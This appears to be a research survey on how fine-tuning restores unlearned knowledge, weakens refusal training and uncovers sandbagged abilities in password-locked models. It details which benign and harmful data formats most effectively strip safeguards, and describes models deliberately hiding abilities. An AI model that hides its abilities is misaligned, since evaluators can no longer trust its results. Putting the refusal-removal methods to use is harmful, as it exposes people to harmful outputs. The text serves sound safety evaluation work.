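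The WMDP experiment compared recovery data that resembled the unlearned text with recovery data that resembled the test questions. The model had unlearned research articles, and five questions tested its knowledge of a passage on enzymes that regulate blood pressure. One recovery set kept sentences from the passage but replaced the words that gave the answers with unrelated ones, so that, for example, an enzyme appeared on the surface of kayaks. The other set copied the form of the five questions but used nonsense content. After about 24 steps, the altered sentences had restored nearly all of the original score, and the nonsense questions much less.

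Surprisingly, false sentences could bring back true answers. However, the altered sentences still named the enzymes and the nonsense questions did not, so topic could explain the difference. The experiment used only five questions, so it is more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring the effect. The pattern effect is well established for TOFU's names and plausible for knowledge from pretraining.

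### How one text can restore another

A first approximation shows when training on a recovery set $R$ will help with a target set $T$. One step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $T$ by

$$\Delta \ell_T \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_T\cdot\nabla \ell_R.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $R$ also makes the target answers more likely. Yoon and colleagues found that, on the unlearned TOFU models, the pattern set's average gradient was much closer to the target's than the topic set's was. The same was true of the activations at the last token.

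Target answers might share an opening, such as "The full name of the author is", before the name, and this opening could produce most of the gradient similarity. To check this, the researchers divided the average loss on the opening by the average loss on the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that unlearning suppressed the opening more than the name.

They then supplied the opening and let the unlearned model continue. It gave the right name about 90% of the time without any relearning, even at stages of unlearning where it no longer answered the plain question. The pattern set may therefore work mainly by restoring the first few words, after which the name follows. Evaluators can run this check before any fine-tuning, with very little computation.

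*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a more general account based on a *kernel*, which measures how much training on one token in one context changes the model's scores for tokens in another. Let $S$ be the probability that an answer does not reveal the forgotten knowledge. At each position in an answer, the model has one distribution over next tokens for answers that will not reveal the knowledge, $\tilde\pi^+$, and another for answers that will, $\tilde\pi^-$. Their total probabilities are $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. Leaving out the sums over positions and examples, a step of fine-tuning changes $S$ by

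$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\left(F_{\text{rebound}}+F_{\text{drive}}\right),\qquad F_{\text{drive}}=(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^{\top}K\,p,$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $p$ is the next token in the recovery data. A negative total means that the knowledge is returning.

Suppose that revealing answers begin with "1948" and the others begin with "Unknown". If $K$ were the identity matrix, so that training on a token affected only that token, recovery data with "1948" in that position would give a driving force of −1, and data with "bread" would give 0. Benign data would then have no driving force, so their effect must come from the links in $K$ between different tokens and contexts. The gradient comparison on TOFU is a rough measurement of those links, because multiplying two gradients combines the kernel with the model's errors on each text.

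The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ is 0.25 when the two kinds of answer are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when revealing answers have a 1% probability. Recovery from deep suppression should therefore start slowly, and an evaluator who stops early could wrongly conclude that the capability had been removed.

The rebound force does not depend on what the recovery data contain. With the same simple kernel and nearly complete suppression, it is roughly $-\sum_i(\tilde\pi^+_i)^2$. This equals −1 if the model always begins its evasive answers in the same way, and −0.1 if it chooses among ten openings with equal probability. Suppression that relies on one stock reply should therefore be easier to reverse. In the paper's experiments on safety training, models trained on less varied replies lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the later training data were general instructions.

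The theory is hard to test directly because nobody can compute these quantities for a large model. JensUn resisted benign data well despite its stock reply, "No idea". This result does not refute the theory, which covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, but it is a reason for caution about applying it to other knowledge.

*Distance Is Not Enough* adds a condition on which weights the recovery data can repair. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds it, so fine-tuning cannot change the weight if the recovery data leave that activation at zero. The researchers used this to build a defence that sets weights to zero if they matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They tested it on a small Llama model by measuring how much forgotten text the model could reproduce. Relearning on retain data raised this measure only from 0.055 to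 0.079, compared with a rise from 0.086 to 0.284 when gradient ascent was the unlearning method. The defence also cut the model's general usefulness to 0.38, compared with 0.60 for a model retrained without the forgotten authors.

### Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning

If unlearning suppresses a repeated sentence pattern, developers can vary the pattern. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in several ways. They removed versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity between the forget questions and the pattern set fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

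After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on the pattern set recovered no names. The loss ratio moved towards 1, meaning unlearning now suppressed names and openings about equally. When the researchers supplied the opening, the model gave the right name in 30% of cases after 25 unlearning steps and never after that. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B protected the model almost as well as those from GPT-4o.

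Paraphrasing also did less damage to facts that the model was meant to keep. The average score on the remembered authors was 0.31, which is still low but higher than the 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. The score on real authors rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and general knowledge hardly changed.

The relearning test favours this defence because the recovery questions use the original pattern, and the defence moves the forget set away from that pattern. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could write recovery questions that ask for other authors' names in the new forms. The defence removed names even when the opening was supplied, which suggests that it might survive this attack, but an evaluator should run the attack before accepting the claim.

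Other work confirms that unlearning a fact in one form often leaves it accessible in another. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much unlearning lowered the probability of correct answers about famous people. Training models to refuse questions lowered this probability by 58% on similar questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank items and 5% on multiple-choice items. Gradient ascent on running text lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank items and 20% on multiple-choice items. They suggest that unlearning methods may suppress particular answer words, which would not affect a multiple-choice answer such as "A".

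Some developers already vary the form of their unlearning data. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each forget question in four ways, pairs the new questions with vague but relevant answers, and adds sentence completions to keep the model from overfitting to questions. On the paper's own measures, it scored 0.81 for forgetting and 0.98 for retention on TOFU. The best baseline in the paper, a version of NPO, forgot more (1.00) but retained much less (0.54). These scores describe the model before any relearning attack, so they don't show whether the variety makes it more robust.

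### Paraphrases in the original training text

The wording from which a model first learned a fact also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases, and then made the models unlearn some of the facts. They used running text for one dataset and question-answer pairs for another.

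Facts were harder to unlearn when only those facts had been paraphrased, and easier when only the facts to be kept had been paraphrased. Unlearning worked better overall when every fact had three paraphrases than when every fact had one. Repetition may explain part of this improvement, since three paraphrases also state a fact three times. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more orderly way.

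How facts were arranged in a passage mattered more. When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning usually removed both at similar rates. Unlearning worked better when the developer wanted to remove everything in a paragraph, or when each fact had its own sentence.

These results concern how well unlearning works before anyone attacks the model, but they are also relevant to choosing a benchmark. TOFU normally teaches each fact in one wording, whereas pretraining usually presents a well-known fact in many wordings and alongside other facts. A sentence pattern that restores TOFU's names may therefore have less influence on facts from pretraining.

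### Does recovery depend on resemblance to the unlearning data?

Many of the results so far suggest that recovery is strongest when the recovery data resemble the data used for unlearning. The table shows whether this hypothesis holds in the main comparisons, including those from earlier sections.

| Study | Unlearned on | Recovered more | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, TOFU | Questions | The same question pattern about other authors, compared with other questions about the same authors | Yes, for wording |
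| Yoon and colleagues, Harry Potter | Fan chat and trivia questions | Trivia about other stories, compared with prose about Harry | Yes, for format |
| Yoon and colleagues, WMDP | Research articles | Altered article sentences, compared with nonsense questions | Yes, for format and topic |
| Feng and colleagues, WMDP | Questions with NPO, documents with RMU | The matching format | Yes, but the method changed too |
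| Qian and colleagues, WMDP with RMU | Prose | Raw text, compared with questions | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues, history | Questions | Questions on neighbouring subjects, compared with unrelated ones | Yes, for topic |
| Hu, Fu and colleagues, WMDP | Research articles | Related text in English or German, compared with gibberish | Yes for topic, no for wording |
| Deeb and Roger | Plain sentences | Whole multiple-choice items, compared with plain text | No |
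| *Distance Is Not Enough*, TOFU with gradient ascent | Questions | Retain questions, compared with the forget questions themselves | No |

Neither topic nor wording is enough to predict the results. The German text is the clearest evidence against an explanation based on wording alone. It shared a subject with the unlearned articles but few of their words, yet fine-tuning on it recovered almost as much as fine-tuning on the English text. TOFU's topic set shared both people and format with the unlearned questions, but fine-tuning on it recovered almost nothing.

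Deeb and Roger's result suggests that the form of the final test also matters, because their test used multiple-choice questions. The altered sentences in the WMDP experiment suggest the opposite, but that experiment had only five test questions. Qian and colleagues' results with SimNPO also fit the hypothesis poorly. It predicts that fine-tuning in the format used for unlearning, whichever that was, should recover more, but raw text and questions led to about equal recovery on WMDP.

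The exception in *Distance Is Not Enough* may have a simpler cause, the damage that gradient ascent did to the small model. The model's general usefulness had fallen to 0.20, and retain data restored it to 0.60, while forget data raised it only to 0.36. Data that repair this damage may recover more than data that closely match the forgotten facts. For a larger model unlearned with RMU, the measure of reproduced text rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with retain data, 0.14 with forget data and 0.76 with both. The retrained model reached only 0.08 with the same mixture, so new learning can explain little of that increase.

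The hypothesis is also easy to fit to results after an experiment, because datasets can resemble each other in format, wording, topic or kind of answer. More experiments of the same kind won't fix this, so evaluators should choose the measure of similarity beforehand. They could compute the similarity between each recovery set's gradient and the gradient on held-out facts, predict which set will recover the most, and then fine-tune on each set to test the prediction.

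Until such tests exist, resemblance to the forget set is a useful guide for choosing recovery data, but low resemblance is a poor reason to exclude data. A benign test should include questions or sentences that follow the forget set's patterns but contain different facts, as well as text that covers the suppressed subject in different wording. If the developer paraphrased the forget set, the recovery data should also use the sentence patterns of the paraphrases.

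## Testing refusal training and deliberately hidden abilities

A model trained to refuse certain questions can usually still answer them, so fine-tuning only has to make refusals less likely, not reteach the facts. Since most refusals open in much the same way, changing the first few words of the reply can be enough. Fine-tuning on harmless answers that get straight to the point may do this, even though they contain nothing about the harmful subject. The style of the recovery data can therefore matter more than its content.

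The measurement also differs, because the evaluator records how often or how fully the model answers harmful requests rather than its accuracy on held-out facts. Benign data is very unlikely to have taught the model those answers, so if it gives more of them after benign fine-tuning, or gives them more fully, the safeguard has almost certainly weakened.

### How benign data weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on several kinds of data and then sent them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies rated 5 before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with answers.

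| Recovery data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples of complete obedience (best run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The amount of training doesn't explain why harmful data did more damage. On Llama, ten harmful examples took five updates, while one pass through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples took about 400. The ten obedience examples did nearly as much damage as 100 harmful ones, although none contained harmful material. However, the test requests for the models trained on obedience examples used the same special wording as their training examples. That wording had not overcome either model's refusals before fine-tuning, but the match may have increased the measured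 damage afterwards.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the benign fine-tuning examples that most weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated the replies for harmfulness and gave none of the original model's replies the top rating. The table shows the share of replies that received the top rating after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

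| 100 training examples | Replies with the top harmfulness rating |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| The same kind of random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca maths questions | 56.3% |
| Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones | 71.0% |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |

He and colleagues kept the instructions and changed only the layout of the answers, so the rewritten lists show the effect of format unusually clearly. Harmful replies more than quadrupled, an increase of more than 40 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation between runs was 8.6 points for the random examples and 5.4 for the rewritten ones. A test with 100 random instructions would have made these refusals look much more robust than they were.

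They also compared gradients to predict which examples would do damage, a method that the TOFU experiments suggested for choosing recovery data. They averaged the gradient over the first ten tokens of each answer. Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful answers failed on Dolly. Fine-tuning on the top 100 examples led to harmful replies to 4.9% of requests, compared with 47.9% for the bottom 100. When they subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers, the figures became 53.3% and 17.5%. The corrected ranking separated the examples even better on Alpaca, with 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100.

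Gradient similarity is still a rough guide. It averaged 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for the school maths problems in GSM8K, yet 100 random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as 100 lists (41.0% and 39.4%). The Alpaca examples selected with one model also weakened other models. In Llama 3 8B, they raised harmful replies to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. An evaluator could therefore keep a fixed set of damaging benign examples and use it on several models.

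*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed for why benign data weaken refusals: safety training may affect mainly the first tokens of a reply or a small share of the weights, and training on a new task may push the weights out of the region where the model behaves safely. The list experiment fits the first-token explanation, since a reply that begins with "1." has already passed the point where a refusal would start. But the rewriting could also change the rest of the answer. Adding only the "1." to one set of answers and only the later list layout to another would show how much the opening matters.

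### The style of the request

Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied style more closely by writing both the training instructions and the harmful test requests in several styles.

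In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 benign examples in each style and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in every style. List-style data weakened refusals most overall, including for requests in other styles. Refusals also weakened sharply when the training and test styles matched. Training data in a mixture of styles weakened refusals least.

A larger experiment used 10,000 benign examples per style and tested each model in the style of its training data. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

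| Style of training and test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

A test with news stories would have shown almost no effect on Gemma's refusals, but legal documents raised the success rate by 44 points. The best style for finding a weakness also differed between the two experiments, since lists did the most damage overall while legal documents did the most when the test matched the training. The changes depend partly on how a model behaved before fine-tuning. Qwen and Llama already answered many harmful requests in Shakespearean English, which left less room for an increase.

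Xiao and colleagues prevented most of this damage by adding 50 examples of safe replies, written in the same style as the training data, to the 10,000 benign examples. For Llama trained on poems, the success rate rose by 39.4 points without safety examples and by 16.6 points with safety examples in their original, varied styles. It fell by 1.5 points when the safety examples were in poem style. This method can help a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith, but it does not protect open weights from an attacker, who can leave the safety examples out.

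### Harmful and benign data in TamperBench

These experiments tried only a few training settings. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely, using nine attacks and 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. They ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, which included three conversation formats. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which considers whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. They kept the highest score among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

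Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, six of them on harmful data. The ninth changes the numerical representation of the prompt, not the model's weights. The table gives mean scores over the 21 models for the six attacks that fine-tune on harmful data. LoRA trains a small number of added weights.

| Recovery data | Weights trained | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | All | 0.82 |
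| Harmful requests with compliant answers | LoRA | 0.81 |
| The same data translated into French | All | 0.76 |
| Harmful data with wording that appeals to a competing aim | LoRA | 0.84 |
| Harmful data with a fixed cue phrase | LoRA | 0.79 |
| Harmful data with wording that asks for an ordinary style | LoRA | 0.76 |

All six kinds draw on the same collection of harmful requests and answers, so they differ mainly in language, wording and how much of the model the attack trains. The differences in results are fairly small. Compared with plain harmful data under LoRA, the added wording changed the mean by between −0.05 and +0.03, and translation into French lowered it by 0.06. The wording that appeals to a competing aim gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, while some other attack was stronger for the other seven.

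Benign data had much less effect than harmful data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 under the malicious attacks. The difference in content may not explain the whole gap, because the benign data were passages from books, while the harmful data were requests with answers. Results from He and colleagues suggest that benign lists or maths answers could have weakened refusals more than book passages did. Adding them to the benchmark would separate the effect of harmful content from that of the request-and-answer format, and give a better estimate of the damage an ordinary customer might do by accident.

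### A defence that passed only the benign test

One of the models was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called contrastive representation learning (CRL). CRL trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't easily give a detailed answer to any one of them. The table compares the defended model with the undefended one.

| Type of attack | Undefended | With CRL |
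|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning (average) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Malicious attacks (average) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Strongest attack | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRL appears to remove about a quarter of the harm when the fine-tuning data contains only book passages, but the benefit disappears when the data is harmful. This is probably because book passages change the representations of harmful prompts only indirectly, whereas harmful examples train the model on those very prompts. Hossain and colleagues did not test this explanation. When they scored the replies with a second, smaller model, CRL received 0.70 under malicious attacks and the undefended model received 0.76. CRL may therefore have some effect against malicious attacks, but not enough to deter an attacker, since the harmful fine-tuning used only 1,350 examples.

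Another defence, TAR, reduced the score of the strongest attack by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with roughly 0.45 for the undefended model, so part of its apparent safety may come from lost ability. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

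Because several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, the researchers also tried a LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They used this attack to tune the settings of two defences, a version of TAR and one called Booster. Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises the model according to how much that step would help an attacker.

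| Model and defence | Weak attack, default defence settings | Weak attack, tuned defence settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Booster's result on Qwen is impressive, and the researchers searched again for the best attack settings after tuning the defence. But every version of both defences scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength LoRA attack. The weak attack had both fewer steps and a smaller share of harmful data, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made Booster look so strong. Running the same number of steps with 2%, 10% and 100% harmful data would show how far the protection extends.

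Larger models were no better protected in preliminary tests. With 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

### Restoring an ability that the model hides

A model may also hide an ability without refusing anything, by giving poor answers that look like its best effort. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. They usually study it with *password-locked models*, which they train to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, train such a model on two sets of examples:

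$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\,y_{\text{weak}})\}\cup\{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\;y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a much weaker model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. The evaluator then fine-tunes the locked model without using the password. Afterwards, the evaluator uses the password to measure how much ability there was to recover. Tests of unlearning on real knowledge rarely have such a reference.

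The number of examples needed to recover a hidden ability depends strongly on their format. In programming, maths and critiquing faulty code, where answers are long, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more information and are harder to memorize. The correct letter in a four-choice question carries at most two bits of information, whereas a worked solution shows the model in detail how to answer. A test that fine-tunes a model on only ten multiple-choice questions could therefore easily miss an ability that one written solution would reveal.

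The quality of the demonstrations matters too. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden level, however many examples they received. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect that a model can do something they can't demonstrate well themselves. They can instead reward the model for correct answers. This often worked, but it failed when the model's visible answers were so poor that it almost never produced a correct one to reward.

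Demonstrations do not have to cover every hidden subject. Training on 512 examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, though the results varied between MMLU subjects. But examples from a subject the researchers had not locked worked poorly. Unlearned models can behave quite differently. Łucki and colleagues found that ten passages of general biology restored most of what RMU had suppressed.

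The amount of data needed also depends on when researchers install the lock. In a small artificial task, recovering the hidden ability took two to four times as many examples in models locked from the start of training as in models locked by later fine-tuning. Most experiments use fine-tuning to lock models, which may lead researchers to underestimate how hard it is to recover abilities that a model learned to hide during its main training.

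### When demonstrations of other tasks fail

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested these methods in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. The two, named Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises.

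Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored both models' hidden performance. Demonstrations of other tasks did almost nothing for Oak, but one answer to a difficult science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. This agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result, because Cedar was hiding its ability on most of the other tasks and Oak was not.

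The auditors misjudged Oak because of the data they trained it on. They ran out of time before they could train on tasks that use software tools, such as the hacking exercises, so they used reasoning and programming tasks instead. Oak did not improve on the hacking exercises, and they classified it as a model that hid nothing. A later run with one demonstration of the hacking exercises raised Oak's score by 35 points.

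The auditors also trained the models to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not return, and scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier researchers had restored hidden abilities with this kind of training, but they often used data much more similar to the tested tasks. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain the earlier results. Training a model to stop refusing is therefore a poor substitute for training it on demonstrations when it may be sandbagging.

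However, a rise in score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. One demonstration raised the score of a model with no hidden abilities by ten points on difficult science questions. Oak gained 35 points, but its password restored only 13, so some of the gain must have come from new learning or from better use of abilities that the lock was not hiding. Evaluators can estimate this effect by giving the same demonstration to a similar model that they know has no hidden abilities, although a demonstration may help different models by different amounts.

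Later work may explain why so few examples can be enough. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Adjusting their activations along one direction to match those of honest answers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A direction found with school science questions also restored hidden answers to WMDP. Performance stayed low until the adjustment crossed a threshold, then recovered. If fine-tuning shifts activations along the same direction, a short run could stop just below the threshold and show no improvement.

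But the direction differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model hide its abilities. Success against a password lock may therefore not carry over to other kinds of sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on correct demonstrations as the most widely used elicitation method, and a strong one. Most of the evidence for its strength still comes from models that researchers locked on purpose.

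### How large the format effects are

The table compares some of the larger and smaller effects from tests of unlearning, refusals and hidden abilities. The scores measure different things, so only the rough sizes of the gaps can be compared.

| Safeguard and test | Weaker recovery data | Stronger recovery data | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on WMDP | Questions | Raw text | 42.5% and 47.3% accuracy |
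| Layered RMU on WMDP, four folds | Questions | Raw text | 27% and 47% accuracy |
| Unlearned names in TOFU | Other questions about the same authors | The same question about other authors | 0% and 80% of names |
| Refusals, benign data | Ordinary answers | Answers rewritten as lists | 13.0% and 55.5% harmful replies |
| Refusals, harmful data | Wording that asks for an ordinary style | Wording that appeals to a competing aim | 0.76 and 0.84 on StrongREJECT |
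| Oak's hidden hacking ability | Demonstrations of other tasks | One demonstration of the tested task | Almost no gain and 35 points |

When the fine-tuning data are benign, their format can change the result of a refusal test about as much as format changes the results of unlearning tests. Format matters much less when the data are harmful, probably because every kind of harmful data already brings the models close to their highest possible scores. In unlearning tests, however, whether the knowledge appears to return can depend on whether the recovery data are prose or questions, even when the data cover the suppressed subject.

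An evaluator with a limited budget can therefore learn a good deal about refusals from one well-tuned attack with harmful data. If accidental damage is a concern, the evaluator should use most of the remaining runs to test different styles of benign data. For a suspected hidden ability, the first run should use a full written demonstration of the task.

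## Choosing how the recovered model is scored

Every relearning test ends with an evaluation, which has its own format. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions gives a model practice for a multiple-choice evaluation that fine-tuning on prose does not. Measured recovery therefore depends on the formats of both the recovery data and the evaluation. In the earlier notation, $R(f)$ becomes $R(f,s)$, the accuracy that a model regains after fine-tuning on format $f$ when scored by method $s$.

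Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, surveyed twelve unlearning methods and found that developers had checked the removal of WMDP knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. After adding open questions, Fan, Wang and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy often made unlearning look more successful than it was.

### Letter, text and free generation

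An evaluator can score a multiple-choice item in three ways. *Letter scoring* shows the model the question with its four options and takes the most probable letter. *Text scoring* shows only the question and takes the option whose wording the model finds most probable. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model compares it with the correct one. Feng and colleagues define letter and text scoring as

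$$\hat{\ell}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid p),\qquad \hat{a}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $p$ is the question together with its options, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Without the division by $|a|$, long answers would nearly always lose.

Suppose the question is where the World Health Organization has its headquarters, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

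| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Tokens | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. New York | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2 | −1.20 |
| B. Geneva | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | −1.61 |
| C. Vienna | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | −3.00 |
| D. Paris | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | −2.30 |

Letter scoring gives B, which is correct. Text scoring gives New York, because "York" is almost certain after "New" and raises the average. If the most probable first word is "Europe", with probability 0.25, free generation gives an answer that isn't among the options.

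Letter and text scoring differ in whether they score an option's letter or its wording, and in whether the model sees the options. Only letter scoring shows the options, which lets the model compare them and rule some out. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator could show the options and still score the wording.

Turning multiple-choice items into open questions is easy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) removes the options, keeps the question unchanged and replaces the correct letter with the text of that answer. This doesn't work for some items, such as those whose answer is "all of the above". O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions from their text-scored version for such reasons.

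Scores from different methods are not interchangeable, even for models that have not undergone unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% by letter on all the biology questions but 46.3% by text on the remaining 1,076. Tulu-3 8B scored 69.6% and 49.8%, so Llama did better by letter and Tulu did better by text. A drop of about 20 points or more from letter to text scores is therefore normal and is not by itself evidence of unlearning.

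### Letters that return without the answers

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them on WMDP's biology questions by answer letter and by answer text. The models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but often did not when scored by text, and the shortfall was largest for models unlearned with NPO. An evaluator would have concluded that NPO had failed if they had scored only by letter, but might have thought it fairly robust if they had scored only by text. The difference between NPO and RMU may come from the unlearning data as well as the method, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison of recovery formats.

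Feng and colleagues found a similar gap with an optimized prompt, which might also inject answers. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the model's answer letter and 26.3% when they scored its answer text. The second figure is hard to interpret because they describe the scoring as open-ended generation in one place and as "maximum text generation" in another. If the model had to choose among four texts, 26.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. If it wrote its answers freely, guesses would almost never be right, so 26.3% would mean that it knew a good deal.

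A model's score by answer letter can also rise even if the model never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which had seen few documents on the subject, by altering the models' activations in a way they had optimized on 32 other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective when the models were scored by answer letter, but not when they were scored by answer text. The researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Before any attack, the strictly filtered model scored at chance by text (24.4%), but not by letter.

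Sondej and Yang found a hint of the same problem in a relearning attack on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy (52%), but in only one of the other seven (14%). The sample is far too small to be conclusive, but it is a reason to check whether recovery is concentrated in questions that a model could guess.

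Fine-tuning on question data risks *false recovery*, in which the model regains only the habit of naming a letter, or skill at choosing among options, and the evaluator mistakes the gain for the return of suppressed knowledge. The choice of scoring can also change which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better when answers were scored by letter, and filtering did slightly better when they were scored by text.

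### Models that don't answer in the right form

Many unlearned models respond to multiple-choice questions with refusals or gibberish. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, therefore reported accuracy both over all questions and over only those the model answered. The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. LLMU is an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. The last column gives accuracy over all questions after fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

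| Model | All questions | Answered questions only | All questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 66.5% | |
| LLMU | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |

The LLMU model answered about 27% of the questions (18.5 / 68.9), and on those it did as well as the original. Fine-tuning then raised its overall score by 48 points, but much of that rise may have come from the model answering more questions. The evaluator would still be right that LLMU had not removed the knowledge, but wrong to say that fine-tuning had restored 48 points of it. The RMU model was much less accurate on the questions it answered, so fine-tuning must have done more than get it to name letters. These comparisons assume that the answered questions are typical, but those questions could easily be the ones that unlearning had affected least.

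In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) counted a response as correctly formatted only if the next token was exactly A, B, C or D. About 40% of the RMU model's responses met this condition, and about 40% of those were correct. A model unlearned with another method, ELM, gave correctly formatted answers 90% of the time, but its accuracy was around 30%. The two models had nearly the same overall score for different reasons.

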